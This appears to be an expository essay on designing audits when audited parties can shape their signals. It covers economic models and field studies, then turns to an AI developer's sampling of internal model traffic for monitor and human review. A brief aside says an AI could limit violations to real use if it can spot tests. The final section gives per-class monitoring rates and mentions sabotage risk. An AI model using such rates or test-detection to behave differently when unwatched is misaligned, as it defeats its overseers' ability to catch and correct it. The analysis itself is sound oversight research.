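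If shaping moves half of the 12 violations that used to score high into the lower-scoring groups, the auditor still finds about 6. Score-based auditing finds fewer violations than uniform auditing only when about 94 percent of the 12 move. But deterrence fails much earlier, because even when only half move, anyone who knows how to lower their score has less than a 1 percent chance of an audit.

### The equalising rule

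To find the best rule, suppose a violator can choose which signal x his report gives off, at a cost c(x). The cost might be the time it takes to forge a receipt, or the money he gives up by stealing less. The signal that a violation gives off naturally costs nothing. If the auditor checks reports with signal x with probability q(x), a violation with that signal is worth

g − (g + F)q(x) − c(x).

The violator picks the signal that makes this as large as possible. If one signal is worth more to him than the others, the auditor should move audits to that signal, because extra audits on signals he wasn't going to choose deter nothing. The auditor runs out of useful moves when every signal worth auditing gives the same payoff, u. Solving for the audit probability gives

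q(x) = (g − c(x) − u)/(g + F),

or zero where this is negative. Full deterrence requires u = 0. An auditor who cannot afford that has to accept a higher u, the value that a violation still has under his rule. (Das and colleagues equalised the payoffs from false benefit claims in the same way, but there the differences came from the size of the claim and not from the price of looking innocent.)

The rule rests on several assumptions:

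- Every violator has the same g, F and costs, cares only about expected value, and gets exactly the signal he pays for.
- Honest parties don't shape their signals, and the auditor knows how their reports look.
- An audit never misses a violation.
- The auditor announces the rates in advance and keeps to them.
- Violations are rare enough that nearly all audits fall on honest reports.

For example, let g = 1 and F = 4, and suppose that of 1,000 honest reports, 800 look clean, 150 look middling and 50 look suspicious. A violation looks suspicious unless the violator changes the signal. To deter all violations, the auditor checks a report with signal x with probability (1 − c(x))/5.

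| Signal | Honest reports | Audit rate if shaping is free | Audit rate if "clean" costs 0.6 and "middling" costs 0.3 | Audit rate if shaping costs 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 800 | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Middling | 150 | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Suspicious | 50 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Audits needed | | 200 | 95 | 10 |

If shaping the signal is free, the signal is useless and the uniform rule is best. If shaping costs at least as much as the violation is worth, the auditor can ignore reports that don't look suspicious and needs to check only 1 percent of all reports. At intermediate costs, the auditor needs to check 9.5 percent.

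Of the 95 audits in the middle case, 64 go to clean reports, 21 to middling ones and 10 to suspicious ones. A clean report has the lowest chance of an audit, at 8 percent, but clean reports are so numerous that they still get the most audits. This makes the commitment problem worse, because someone will eventually ask why the auditor spends two-thirds of his time on audits of innocent-looking reports that find nothing wrong.

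No other rule would let the auditor deter violations with fewer audits. A violator could pick his signal at random, in the same proportions as honest people: clean 80 percent of the time, middling 15 percent and suspicious 5 percent. His chance of an audit would then equal the overall audit rate under any rule. His signals would cost him 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.525 on average, so deterring him requires an overall rate of at least (1 − 0.525)/5, or 9.5 percent.

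In general, let c̄ be the average cost of imitating an honest report. The overall audit rate cannot be lower than

(g − c̄ − u)/(g + F).

The equalising rule reaches this minimum as long as no single signal costs more than g − u. (If one does, the formula for the minimum still works when the auditor counts its cost as g − u. With prohibitive costs in the example, the average is then 0.95 and the rate is 1 percent.)

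The formula shows that the auditor saves audits in proportion to the cost of imitating an honest report. If that cost is low, the signal saves few audits, however accurate it is for people who don't shape their signals. Suppose a score flags every ordinary violation and never flags an honest report. If a violator can pay 0.6 to look exactly like an honest person, the auditor still has to check 8 percent of the clean reports.

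It also shows that making clean reports harder to imitate saves more audits than making middling ones harder to imitate. Raising the cost of looking clean by 0.1 saves 16 audits per 1,000 reports, while raising the cost of looking middling by the same amount saves 3, because few honest reports look middling.

### When the budget is too small

With only 50 audits and the intermediate costs, the auditor can push the value of a violation down to u = 0.225. The rates are then 3.5 percent for clean reports, 9.5 percent for middling ones and 15.5 percent for suspicious ones. This is much better than either of the simpler rules:

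| Rule with 50 audits | Violator's best choice | Value of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Look suspicious, at no cost | 0.75 |
| Most suspicious first | Look middling and face no audit | 0.70 |
| Equalising | All three signals are equally good | 0.225 |

When the audited party can shape the signal, auditing the most suspicious reports first barely beats auditing at random, although it had a large advantage when nobody could shape the signal. It also needs more audits for full deterrence. An auditor who checks every suspicious and middling report before any clean one needs 200 audits for those two groups and another 64 to make the clean signal unprofitable, for a total of 264. The uniform rule needs only 200.

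With 15 audits or fewer, the equalising rule audits no clean reports. The violator then gains enough from the signals that are easier to produce that giving up 0.6 to look clean isn't worthwhile. So an auditor with very few audits can concentrate on suspicious reports even when people can shape them, but has to start checking clean ones as the number of audits grows.

### When lying is free

Economists use a similar scale for how much a person loses by lying. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) describe its two ends in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. In models of cheap talk, a liar loses nothing. In models of verifiable disclosure, people can stay silent but cannot lie, as if the loss were infinite. Navin Kartik connected the two by making the loss finite. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu instead vary the accuracy of a lie detector, from one that gives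 alarms at random to one that is never wrong.

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) prove a result for the cheap-talk end of the scale. They consider agencies that use a score to decide who gets a benefit or escapes an investigation. The score combines facts the agency already knows, such as welfare payments, with facts the applicant reports about himself, such as whether he has used drugs. Everyone who scores above a threshold gets the benefit. An applicant can freely report anything, but if an audit finds a lie, he loses the benefit and pays a fine.

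With a benefit worth 1 and a fine of F, a successful lie is worth 1 − (1 + F)p, where p is the chance of an audit. This is the equalising payoff with c(x) = 0. Estornell and colleagues look for the rule that minimises the value of the best available lie. They show that the agency should audit everyone who could have gained by lying with the same probability. Every lie that gets an applicant over the threshold brings the same benefit, so if the agency audited some of these lies less often, liars would choose those.

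Even when shaping is free, a signal remains useful to the extent that the audited party doesn't control it, so the agency shouldn't audit all applicants at the same rate. It should skip anyone whose known facts already guarantee the benefit and anyone whose report leaves him without it. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, F is 4, and on average 200 of them submit a successful report that somebody in their position might have made up. The agency needs an average of 40 audits to give each of these a 20 percent chance of being audited, compared with 200 if it drew lots among all the applicants.

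The agency should always audit someone whose combination of answers cannot be true. This does not reduce deterrence elsewhere, because all the other applicants in the analysis are honest.

The rule can be hard to apply because the agency has to work out, for each successful applicant, whether some plausible set of true facts would have put him below the threshold. Estornell and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is easy when the agency can readily tell whose reports must be true. Calculating how much temptation remains under the best rule can be harder still, even with two applicants, but an agency can often estimate it by simulation.

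The result also changes when the benefit is scarce. If only the 100 highest-scoring applicants get housing, an audit that removes one of them lets another in, and an applicant can't be sure that a lie will succeed. The best rule then has no simple form, but auditing the 100 winners at the same rate is still reasonable. If the fine is 4, this takes 20 audits to make every lie unprofitable. With only 10 audits, the best lie might be worth up to 0.5 more under the uniform rule than under the ideal one.

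The model assumes that the risk of an audit is the only downside to lying. Estornell and colleagues note that real lies may also take thought or money, and suggest extending the model to include this. Once some lies take more thought or money than others, the equalising rule is better than equal audit rates.

### When only some people can switch off a flag

In their insurance model, Dionne and colleagues treat shaping the signal as a skill rather than something people buy. They suppose that someone filing a false claim can switch off each red flag with probability s. Some people know before filing that they can do this, while others find out only afterward.

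Suppose a flag appears on 50 percent of false claims and 10 percent of honest ones when no one manipulates it. If a share s of fraudsters can switch it off, it appears on (1 − s) × 50 percent of false claims.

| Fraudsters who can switch off the flag | False claims with the flag | Honest claims with the flag | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1 |

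The flag remains useful until s reaches 80 percent. In general, it carries some information as long as (1 − s) times its rate among false claims exceeds its rate among honest ones. If more than 80 percent of fraudsters switched it off, unflagged claims would be more suspicious than flagged ones, and fraudsters would have a reason to leave it on.

A flag can stop being worth an investigation long before it becomes uninformative. In the car insurance data, where 8 percent of claims were fraudulent, an investigation broke even at a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. If the flag in the table were the only evidence, its ratio would fall below that level once 36 percent of fraudsters could switch it off. The insurer would then lose money investigating flagged claims, unless the audits prevented enough fraud to make up for it.

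Dionne and colleagues prove that a threshold rule is still best when fraudsters can manipulate the signal. The insurer still ranks claims by their likelihood ratio and investigates all those above a cut-off, but it recalculates the ratios for a typical fraudster who manipulates what he can. If fraudsters differ in skill, the insurer gives more weight to those on whom additional audits would save the most money. Manipulation moves the ROC curve towards the diagonal, so the insurer catches less fraud for the same number of wasted investigations.

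The equalising rule doesn't apply here because switching off a flag takes no effort for those who can do it and is impossible for the rest. A fraudster removes every flag he can. The original argument for ranking claims still applies to the remaining flags because he can't control them. If everyone could switch off every flag, the insurer would have to go back to choosing claims at random.

The proof makes the simplifying assumption that a person's skill at hiding flags is unrelated to his scruples. Dionne and colleagues point out that people with few scruples have the most to gain from learning to hide flags, so over time the most willing fraudsters may also become the most skilled. The flags would then work worst on the people who commit the most fraud.

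### Audits as prices

Strategic classification is a branch of computer science that studies how to score people who change their behaviour in response to the score. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) add audits to this problem, with a separate audit rate for each feature that someone could fake. If getting caught by an audit leaves an applicant worse off by Δ than a successful fake would, auditing a feature at rate p lowers the expected payoff from faking it by pΔ.

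In their example, a lender looks at income, a professional credential and self-reported assets. A rejected applicant can get accepted honestly by earning the credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by raising his income, at a cost of 0.8. He could also overstate his income, at a cost of 0.3, or invent assets, at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and Δ is 2.

| | Price of faking income | Price of faking assets | Price of earning the credential | What the applicant does |
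|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% audit rate | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fakes assets |
| 40% audit rate | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Earns the credential |

The higher rate deters the applicant but is more than the lender needs. The applicant can always get 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by earning the credential, so the lender only has to reduce the value of faking to u = 0.4. That takes audit rates of 15 percent for income and 20 percent for assets, which are also the rates that the equalising rule gives. Without the credential, the applicant's best honest option would be to raise his income, which would leave him only 0.2, and the audit rates would have to rise to 25 and 30 percent. With no honest option at all, they would have to be 35 and 40 percent. Offering people an honest way to get what they want can therefore reduce the amount of auditing needed.

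Without audits, a lender who knows that applicants invent assets may have to ignore the asset figure, even though it is informative about honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that audits can make such a feature usable again. They also find that the lender should audit at the lowest rate that deters faking, because real audits make mistakes. Suppose faking costs 0.2, Δ is 5, and an audit wrongly condemns a quarter of the honest applicants it checks. A 16 percent audit rate deters all faking and wrongly condemns 4 percent of honest applicants. A higher rate would only condemn more of them, and at 80 percent they would stop applying.

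The example assumes that the chance of detection depends on which feature the applicant fakes, not on how much he exaggerates it. If large exaggerations are easier to detect, he may do better by exaggerating several features a little. An auditor who sets the audit rate for each feature separately would underestimate how much the applicant can gain this way.

### When there are several ways to cheat

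Setting the audit rates becomes difficult when people have different options. Suppose each applicant could fake either of two documents, the pair differs between applicants, and faking a document becomes unprofitable once it is audited 50 percent of the time. Auditing only one document in a pair achieves nothing, because the applicant fakes the other. A lender with enough staff to audit 10 documents at that rate should choose the 10 that contain the most complete pairs. If there are 100 documents, the lender has about 17 trillion possible sets of 10 to choose from.

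Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this problem is NP-hard, and that even approximating the best answer is hard under standard assumptions. The difficulty comes from combining a fixed limit on inspections with overlapping options. The best rates are easy to compute if the lender can buy any number of audits at a constant price, and computing them is also manageable when only a few features need auditing.

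A hospital privacy office with a fixed staff faces a similar problem. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, employees open patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day, and the system raises more than 30,000 alerts. An alert may mean, for example, that the employee and the patient share a surname or are neighbours. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) ask which types of alert the office should check first, given that a snooping employee knows the policy and can choose whose record to open.

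The employee can change which alert he raises by choosing a different victim, but to raise a safer one he must give up the record he really wanted to see. If the office checks alerts in a fixed order of priority, he can pick a record whose alerts come late in the queue, after the staff have run out of time. Yan and colleagues therefore have the office draw the order at random each time and cap the audits for each type of alert, so that one type cannot use up the whole budget.

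The first test used a small invented case with five employees and four types of alert, which together produced about 19 routine alerts per period. With a budget of 10 audits, the best policy allowed at most three audits of each type. It started with the alerts for the most valuable records 53 percent of the time and with those for the least valuable records 47 percent of the time. The least valuable type came first so often because it had the most routine alerts, and three audits covered only about half of them. As the budget grew from 2 to 8 audits, the employees' combined expected gain from snooping fell from 12.3 to slightly below zero.

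On 28 days of real hospital logs and on a public set of credit applications, the calculated policy did better than three simpler ones. Always checking the most serious type of alert first tended to do very poorly because attackers could predict it. Random orders did worse than the calculated policy even with well-chosen caps. An auditor can therefore lose a lot by randomising with the wrong probabilities.

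In the hospital test, the policy deterred every potential attacker with 90 audits, less than a quarter of the average number of alerts. That budget looks too low for the stakes in the test. If an attacker loses 1 by opening a record, then gains 10 if he gets away with it or loses another 15 if he doesn't, deterring him takes an audit rate of 36 percent. Surname alerts, which carry those stakes, average 183 a day and would need 66 audits by themselves. The result probably depends on which alerts the 50 employees in the sample could raise. Yan and colleagues describe their payoffs as ad hoc, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the budget.

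### What the auditor has to know

The equalising rule requires the auditor to know what shaping costs, and overestimating that cost does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose he thinks looking clean costs 0.6 when it really costs 0.4. He then audits clean reports at 8 percent, so a violation with a clean signal is worth 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 and nobody is deterred. If he thinks it costs 0.4 when it really costs 0.6, he audits clean reports at 12 percent instead of 8, which wastes 32 audits per 1,000 reports but still deters violations.

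The same problem arises when people differ, because the auditor can deter everybody only by basing each rate on the lowest cost that anyone faces. If 10 people out of 1,000 can shape their signals at no cost, the 95-audit rule leaves each of them a gain of 0.6. Deterring them would require a 20 percent rate on everything, which adds 105 audits, so the auditor may prefer to let them go. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion for people who differ in how much they would lose if an audit exposed them. With a uniform rate, the auditor usually does best by deterring those with the most to lose and tolerating violations by the rest, so some remaining violations don't mean the audits have failed.

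An auditor who doesn't know the costs can try different rates and see what happens. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti calculate how much a firm loses this way, compared with using the best fixed rates from the start, if it sees only its own payoff after each applicant. With a single feature to audit, the total loss can grow roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of applicants. At that rate, eight times as many applicants mean four times the total loss, so the loss per applicant only halves. The total loss grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of T, if each person has only one feature he would fake and the gains from faking are spread smoothly across people, with large gains no more common than small ones.

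These learning rates assume that a new person arrives every time and responds only to the current rule. If the same people return, they can behave well while the auditor experiments, leading him to conclude that a low audit rate is enough.

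## What do audited parties do once they learn the rule?

Four field studies measured how people respond to audit rules they know or can work out. Firms in Spain and Ecuador changed the figures on their tax returns, while fish sellers in Chile and drunk drivers in India changed where and when they broke the law.

### Staying just under the line

Since 1995, a special unit of the Spanish tax authority has monitored firms that report more than €6 million in yearly revenue. Firms above and below that threshold pay the same taxes and file the same forms, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and its auditors are better qualified. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied the accounts of firms that reported between €3 million and €9 million in yearly revenue from 1995 to 2007.

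They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of reported revenue, leaving out the range around €6 million, and compared the curve with the actual number of firms in that range. More firms than the curve predicted reported slightly less than €6 million, and fewer reported slightly more. On average, firms in that range had cut their reported revenue by about €94,000, or 1.6 percent. Many hadn't cut it, so those that did must have cut more, between €276,000 and €520,000. The lower figure implies that only about a third of the firms with a reason to report less than €6 million did so.

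The signal here is the firm's self-reported size. A firm that hides sales to look smaller may need a second set of books, or may have to turn away customers who want to pay by card. These difficulties probably explain why so many firms stayed where they were.

The accounts suggest that at least part of the drop in sales was misreporting, though some firms may really have sold less to stay small. Firms just below the line reported more spending on materials and less on wages, relative to revenue, than firms just above it. A firm that overstates its materials and understates its wages pays less in profit tax, value-added tax and payroll tax, so one would expect this pattern from evasion, and a real cut in production would not produce it. Firms below the line also reported lower taxable profit, at about 5 percent compared with 6 percent above it.

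The response was strongest among manufacturers and wholesalers, whose customers are mostly other firms that keep records of what they buy. Extra auditors can learn much more from those records than from a restaurant's cash sales, so restaurants had less reason to avoid the auditors.

Nobody has tested whether randomness would help in Spain. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate large gains from extending the unit's work to smaller firms, but if the threshold were lowered, firms could keep their reported revenue just under the new one. The equalising rule suggests removing the jump in monitoring at the threshold. For example, firms below €6 million could face a chance of closer monitoring that rises gradually with their revenue, so that a firm would gain very little by hiding its last €100,000.

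### Correcting one figure and changing another

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 firms that had declared less revenue than appeared in other sources, such as their customers' tax filings and credit card records. It asked them to correct their returns for earlier years. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) tracked the responses in *Dodging the Taxman*. The sales were long past, so firms could change only what they reported.

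Between 11 and 19 percent of the firms filed a correction, depending on the round. When the email stated the missing amount, firms that raised their reported revenue raised it by 93 cents for each missing dollar. But firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue.

The paper's sample letter shows a firm that declared $190,500 when the authority had counted $255,300. At the average rates, such a firm would add about $60,300 of revenue and $57,900 of costs. Its taxable profit would rise by about $2,400 and its tax bill by about $510. If it left its costs unchanged, it would owe about $12,800 more.

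The firms closed the gap between two revenue figures that had made them look suspicious, and moved the false entry to a part of the return that the authority couldn't check by computer. This took almost no effort, because they didn't have to send any documents. They most often changed the line "Other Administrative Costs". Checking those costs requires an in-person audit, the expense that computer matching was meant to avoid.

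Some firms may have forgotten both the sales and the costs that went with them. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because more than half of the emails concerned gaps of over $50,000 and 28 percent of the firms had originally reported no revenue.

Firms had also been shaping another signal before the emails arrived: their profit as a share of revenue. Tax officials said they look closely at this ratio when they choose audits, and many owners and accountants said they watch it. A firm can hide profit without lowering the ratio by understating both revenue and costs, so it looks like a smaller business with normal margins. In 26 percent of all returns, firms reported lower costs than their suppliers' and import records showed. Many of these firms owed no tax and had little reason to list every cost, but firms that did owe tax also underreported costs in 5 percent of their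 returns.

The authority chose which firms to email partly by the size of the gap, so the study can't show what random selection would have done. The section on shaping the signal suggests one use for random selection. If firms had known that the authority would thoroughly audit a random share of the corrected returns, inventing costs would have carried a risk.

### Learning where the inspectors look

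Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while it reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to test ways of enforcing the ban. Vendors travel in groups between street markets, typically visiting each market twice a week. The researchers randomly assigned inspections among 106 of these groups in 2015. Of the groups that were inspected, 39 had a predictable schedule and 44 had inspections on days that varied from week to week. Some groups got one visit a week and others got several. Undercover shoppers for the study then tried to buy hake.

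The inspections reduced illegal sales but didn't end them. Predictable inspections became less effective over time because vendors learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets. (An AI system that could tell a test from real use could similarly limit its violations to real use.) Vendors also stopped displaying the fish and sold it from hiding places. Surprisingly, frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones.

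Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which a vendor learns from each visit that inspectors come more often than she thought, which discourages her from selling. But she also learns how they search, for example that they rarely open the coolers at the back of the stall.

In the notation used so far, suppose that hiding the fish costs the vendor c and defeats an inspection with probability h. Selling from under the counter is then worth

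g − (g + F)p(1 − h) − c,

and it stops paying once

p ≥ (g − c)/((g + F)(1 − h)).

With g = 1, F = 4 and c = 0.1, the inspection rate needed to deter her rises quickly as she gets better at hiding:

| Chance that hiding defeats an inspection | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 20% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 70% | 60% |

A 30 percent inspection rate deters a newcomer, but it no longer deters her once she has been through enough inspections to be able to fool the inspectors more than 40 percent of the time. She reaches that point sooner when inspections are more frequent.

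Whether fewer inspections work better depends on how long the ban lasts. In a simulation, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak compare inspection rates of 50 and 30 percent per period. The higher rate does better at first, worse between about the 12th and 24th periods, and better again after that, because by then vendors have learned all they can. The lower rate suits a ban that lasts a month, but a permanent ban would need enough inspections to deter people who already know the tricks.

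The advantage of unpredictable visits also depends on the time scale and the number of inspectors. Say the vendors alternate between two markets, and the inspectors can visit one market 60 percent of the time or each market 30 percent of the time. If hiding still fails, visiting each market 30 percent of the time is enough to stop sales in both. Once hiding works 60 percent of the time, those visits stop sales in neither market, while visiting one market 60 percent of the time still stops sales there. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove in general that, with few inspectors, concentrating on one market is better in the long run, even though everyone knows which one it is.

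Changing days or keeping fish in a cooler cost vendors little, though they lost the customers who would have bought from an open display. Unpredictable visits cost the fisheries service more than regular ones because inspectors had to be on call for longer. A campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking people not to buy hake in September was almost as cost-effective as the inspections. The campaign gave vendors no inspection schedule to learn, and the government later expanded it.

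### Moving the checkpoint

Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan could avoid a police checkpoint by taking another road. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) tested whether moving the checkpoint would prevent this. Some police stations kept their drunk-driving checkpoint at the single best location, while others rotated it among three. Stations ran checkpoints one to three times a week, between 7 and 10 pm, for one to three months, according to the *Neighborhood* summary of the trial by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy.

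Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, even though the police put them where they expected the most benefit. Banerjee and colleagues also found clear evidence that drivers learned about the checkpoints and responded strategically.

Suppose police run a checkpoint on three nights a week. If it is always on the same road, a driver who uses that road every night meets it on 43 percent of nights. Once he knows this, he can avoid it by taking another road. If the police rotate among three roads, he meets a checkpoint on 14 percent of nights whichever of them he takes, so switching doesn't help. A detour takes only a few minutes, so this is close to the case in which shaping takes no effort and equal audit rates are best.

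Accounts of the trial differ on some details. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* gives a sample of 183 police stations, while the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy counts 147 with checkpoints and 76 without, or 223 in total. The News Minute's *19 die daily in drunk-driving mishaps in India* says the reductions cover a two-month crackdown and the following six weeks, while Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* says the effect lasted up to three months after the programme ended.

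The fixed checkpoints failed because drivers learned about them, and learning takes time. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* notes in its registry entry that police may be able to use this delay to concentrate on the most productive location before drivers catch on. Targeting and randomness can therefore both be useful, with targeting most useful early on.

### Should the rule be secret?

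An auditor who selects reports at random has to keep the draw secret, but not the rule. The police in Rajasthan, for example, could have announced that their checkpoints rotate without losing anything, as long as nobody knew where each night's checkpoint would be. It is less clear whether an auditor should keep a rule secret when it relies on particular signs of suspicion.

The main argument for keeping such a rule secret is that people can't shape a signal if they don't know what the auditor is looking for. Spanish firms could aim for a figure just under €6 million because they knew where the threshold was. In the earlier example with 50 audits, a violator who knows that the auditor checks only suspicious-looking reports can still gain 0.70. If he doesn't know the rule and leaves his report looking suspicious, he is certain to face an audit and loses 4.

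Under the equalising rule with the same 50 audits, a violation is worth 0.225 to him whether or not he knows the rule. The secret rule is much better until it is discovered and much worse afterwards, so the choice between the two depends largely on how long it will stay secret.

### How secrets get out

In Ecuador, the authority kept secret how it chose whom to notify, but firms still knew that auditors cared about profit rates. The Chilean vendors learned the inspectors' schedule and habits by watching them. People can also learn from each other. In *The Effects of Communication Among Taxpayers on Compliance*, Alm, Jackson and McKee cite an estimate from American state data for 1977 to 1986 that audits raised six dollars indirectly for every dollar they raised directly. The IRS doesn't announce changes in its audit rate, so other taxpayers must hear about them some other way.

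Dionne and colleagues include this kind of hearsay in their insurance model. Before deciding whether to file a false claim, a policyholder hears about some false claims other people made and whether the insurer investigated them. He combines this with what he already believed.

Suppose he first believes that the insurer investigates 10 percent of false claims, about as firmly as if he had seen ten such claims and one had been investigated. He then hears about five more. If the true rate is 60 percent, three of the five were investigated on average, and his estimate rises to 4/15, or about 27 percent. If the true rate is 20 percent, one was investigated on average, and his estimate rises to only 2/15, or about 13 percent. With a deterrence threshold of 20 percent, he gives up on fraud when the true rate is 60 percent but not when it is 20 percent.

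His estimate moves only a third as much as the true rate, so audits deter him less than they would if he knew that rate. But the insurer's threshold rule holds, because a higher rate still makes him more cautious.

In that model, people hear how often the insurer investigates, but not what prompted the investigations. Such gossip helps the insurer when people underestimate the risk of being investigated. But people who learn what prompted an investigation know which red flags to hide, and the insurer then has the problem of manipulated flags described in the previous section.

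### Does publicity deter?

A threat can deter people only if they know about it, so secrecy can also make audits less effective. In the first round of emails in Ecuador, the authority didn't say how much revenue it had found. Firms that raised their revenue did so by only 36 cents for each dollar of the gap, compared with 93 cents when they saw the amount. They seem to have underestimated what the authority knew. (The rounds covered different tax years, and the authority had changed how it selected firms, so this was not a controlled comparison.)

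By disclosing its figure, the authority also told firms how much revenue they could safely leave out. The figure was only a lower bound on their true revenue, since cash sales to consumers mostly leave no record with anyone else. More than a third of the firms that filed a correction after seeing the figure matched it exactly.

Whether to publish an audit rate therefore depends partly on the rate people already expect. An insurer that investigates 60 percent of false claims should say so if its customers expect 10 percent, while a tax authority that audits 1 percent of returns has more to gain from saying nothing if taxpayers expect 5 percent.

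Alm and colleagues tested the effect of publicity in a laboratory. Students in groups of eight earned money over 30 rounds and decided how much of it to declare. The tax rate was 35 percent. The students always knew the chance of an audit, which was 5, 10, 30 or 40 percent. By the paper's formula, hiding income pays at any audit rate below two-thirds, so a student who cared only about expected money would have declared nothing.

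In one version, the experimenters announced the number of audits after each round. Honesty fell, although they had expected it to rise. In another version, students could send their group one of a fixed set of messages, such as "I was audited and reported all my taxes". Nobody could verify the messages. They tended to increase honesty, although at very low audit rates students who could send them were less honest than students who could not.

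The small size of the groups may explain part of this. At a 5 percent audit rate, there is a 70 percent chance that none of a student's seven groupmates was audited, so truthful messages mostly give him more evidence that audits are rare. At a 30 percent rate, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them was audited. Group size doesn't explain why the official counts lowered honesty overall. Alm and colleagues call their results preliminary and had not yet analysed which messages the students sent. Their experiment also can't show what happens when the audit rate itself is secret.

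### When the auditor's skill is the secret

An auditor can publish the rule and still hide how good the audits are. *Signaling with Audits* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a tax authority that may be strong or weak. A strong authority discovers a taxpayer's true income whenever it audits him, while a weak one learns nothing and accepts his report. Taxpayers see the audit rule but don't know which kind of authority they face.

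In the example used for commitment, half of 1,000 taxpayers owe 20, an audit costs 8, and anyone caught pays the tax plus a fine of 20. An authority known to be strong could deter evasion by auditing half of the "I owe nothing" returns. If taxpayers think there is a 20 percent chance that the authority is weak, the audit rate has to rise to 20/(0.8 × 40), or 62.5 percent, because a liar loses 40 only if he is audited and the authority is strong. If both kinds of authority announce that rate, everyone who owes tax may pay it. The weak authority then collects 10,000 and spends 2,500 on audits without having to catch anyone.

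A higher fine can undo this outcome. If the fine triples to 60, an audit rate of 31.25 percent is enough to keep people honest, and the authority would have 8,750 left after paying for audits. But a strong authority can now do better by announcing a slightly lower rate. If everyone responds by lying, it collects 80 from each person it catches and ends up with almost 10,000. If they stay honest, it saves a little on audits. It gains in both cases, so full honesty can't last. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a cap on penalties can improve compliance, unlike in Becker's model.

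A strong authority may also waste money to prove that it is strong. Suppose an audit costs 24 instead of 8, and the fine is 20 again. A weak authority collects nothing if taxpayers know it is weak, so it will copy the strong one whenever copying brings in more than it costs. The strong authority can prevent this by auditing about 83 percent of low reports, which uses up the entire 10,000 it collects. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that a lavish head office could serve the same purpose.

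An outsider can't tell the two kinds of authority apart by their hit rates, because both find nothing when everyone pays. The companion paper, *Audits as Signals* (2013), lists uninformative hit rates among its main results. A better test would be to plant false returns and see whether auditors find them.

The model covers only one round of reports, so its taxpayers can't learn from experience as taxpayers in Chile did. While everyone is honest, taxpayers can't discover that an authority is weak, because auditing an honest person doesn't reveal whether the auditor could have caught a liar. But a few people who lie, pass an audit and tell their friends are enough to expose the weakness.

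### Giving reasons

Keeping the flags secret is also hard on honest people. Under the best threshold that Dionne and colleagues calculated, the insurer would investigate roughly 19,000 honest claims out of 500,000. Someone whose payment is delayed for weeks may reasonably ask why, and can't dispute a mistaken flag without knowing what it was. Secrecy also makes it difficult for anyone outside the company to discover whether a flag is unfair to a whole group of customers.

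Whenever an insurer explains why it audited a claim, it reveals part of its list of hidden flags, and a few hundred claimants comparing letters could reconstruct much of that list. Random selection avoids this problem, because "your claim was drawn by lot" is a complete explanation that helps nobody cheat. An auditor who follows the equalising rule can also safely publish the audit rate for each type of report. An insurer that relies on hidden flags could let an outside reviewer inspect the full list, although claimants would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the insurer.

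## How do AI developers divide a limited amount of human review?

AI developers use their own models for much of their work, and the models produce far more than the staff can read. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued a *Risk Report* that considers what would happen if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little human oversight. The report calls serious sabotage highly plausible in that case, with the likelihood depending partly on how closely the company monitors the models.

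Anthropic's published figures show how one developer combines cheap readings by monitors with full audits by people.

### From internal traffic to 50 cases a week

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, gives the share of each kind of internal traffic that a monitor reads. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, lists these rates:

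| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written-out reasoning, from common agent software | The output only | 100% |
| Other outputs with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | The output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have a large effect, from common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
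| Everything else | The prompt and the output | About 0.02% |

The monitors are themselves Claude models, and they read transcripts offline, after the fact. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems.

Anthropic sorts traffic into classes before anyone reads it and samples them at different rates, an approach that resembles Scotchmer's audit classes. A monitor checks a high-impact tool call from a coding agent 125 times as often as ordinary tool use. If the draw within each class is random, the monitors' checks follow a uniform rule with a different rate for each class. Human review is signal-contingent, because people see only what the monitors and the filter let through, so the arrangement as a whole is mixed.

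Because developers know the sampling rates, they can also apply the weighting described earlier. Each confirmed violation in the 25 percent class represents 4 violations, and each one in the 0.2 percent class represents 500. The resulting total includes only violations that the monitors can recognise, since the others have no chance of human review.

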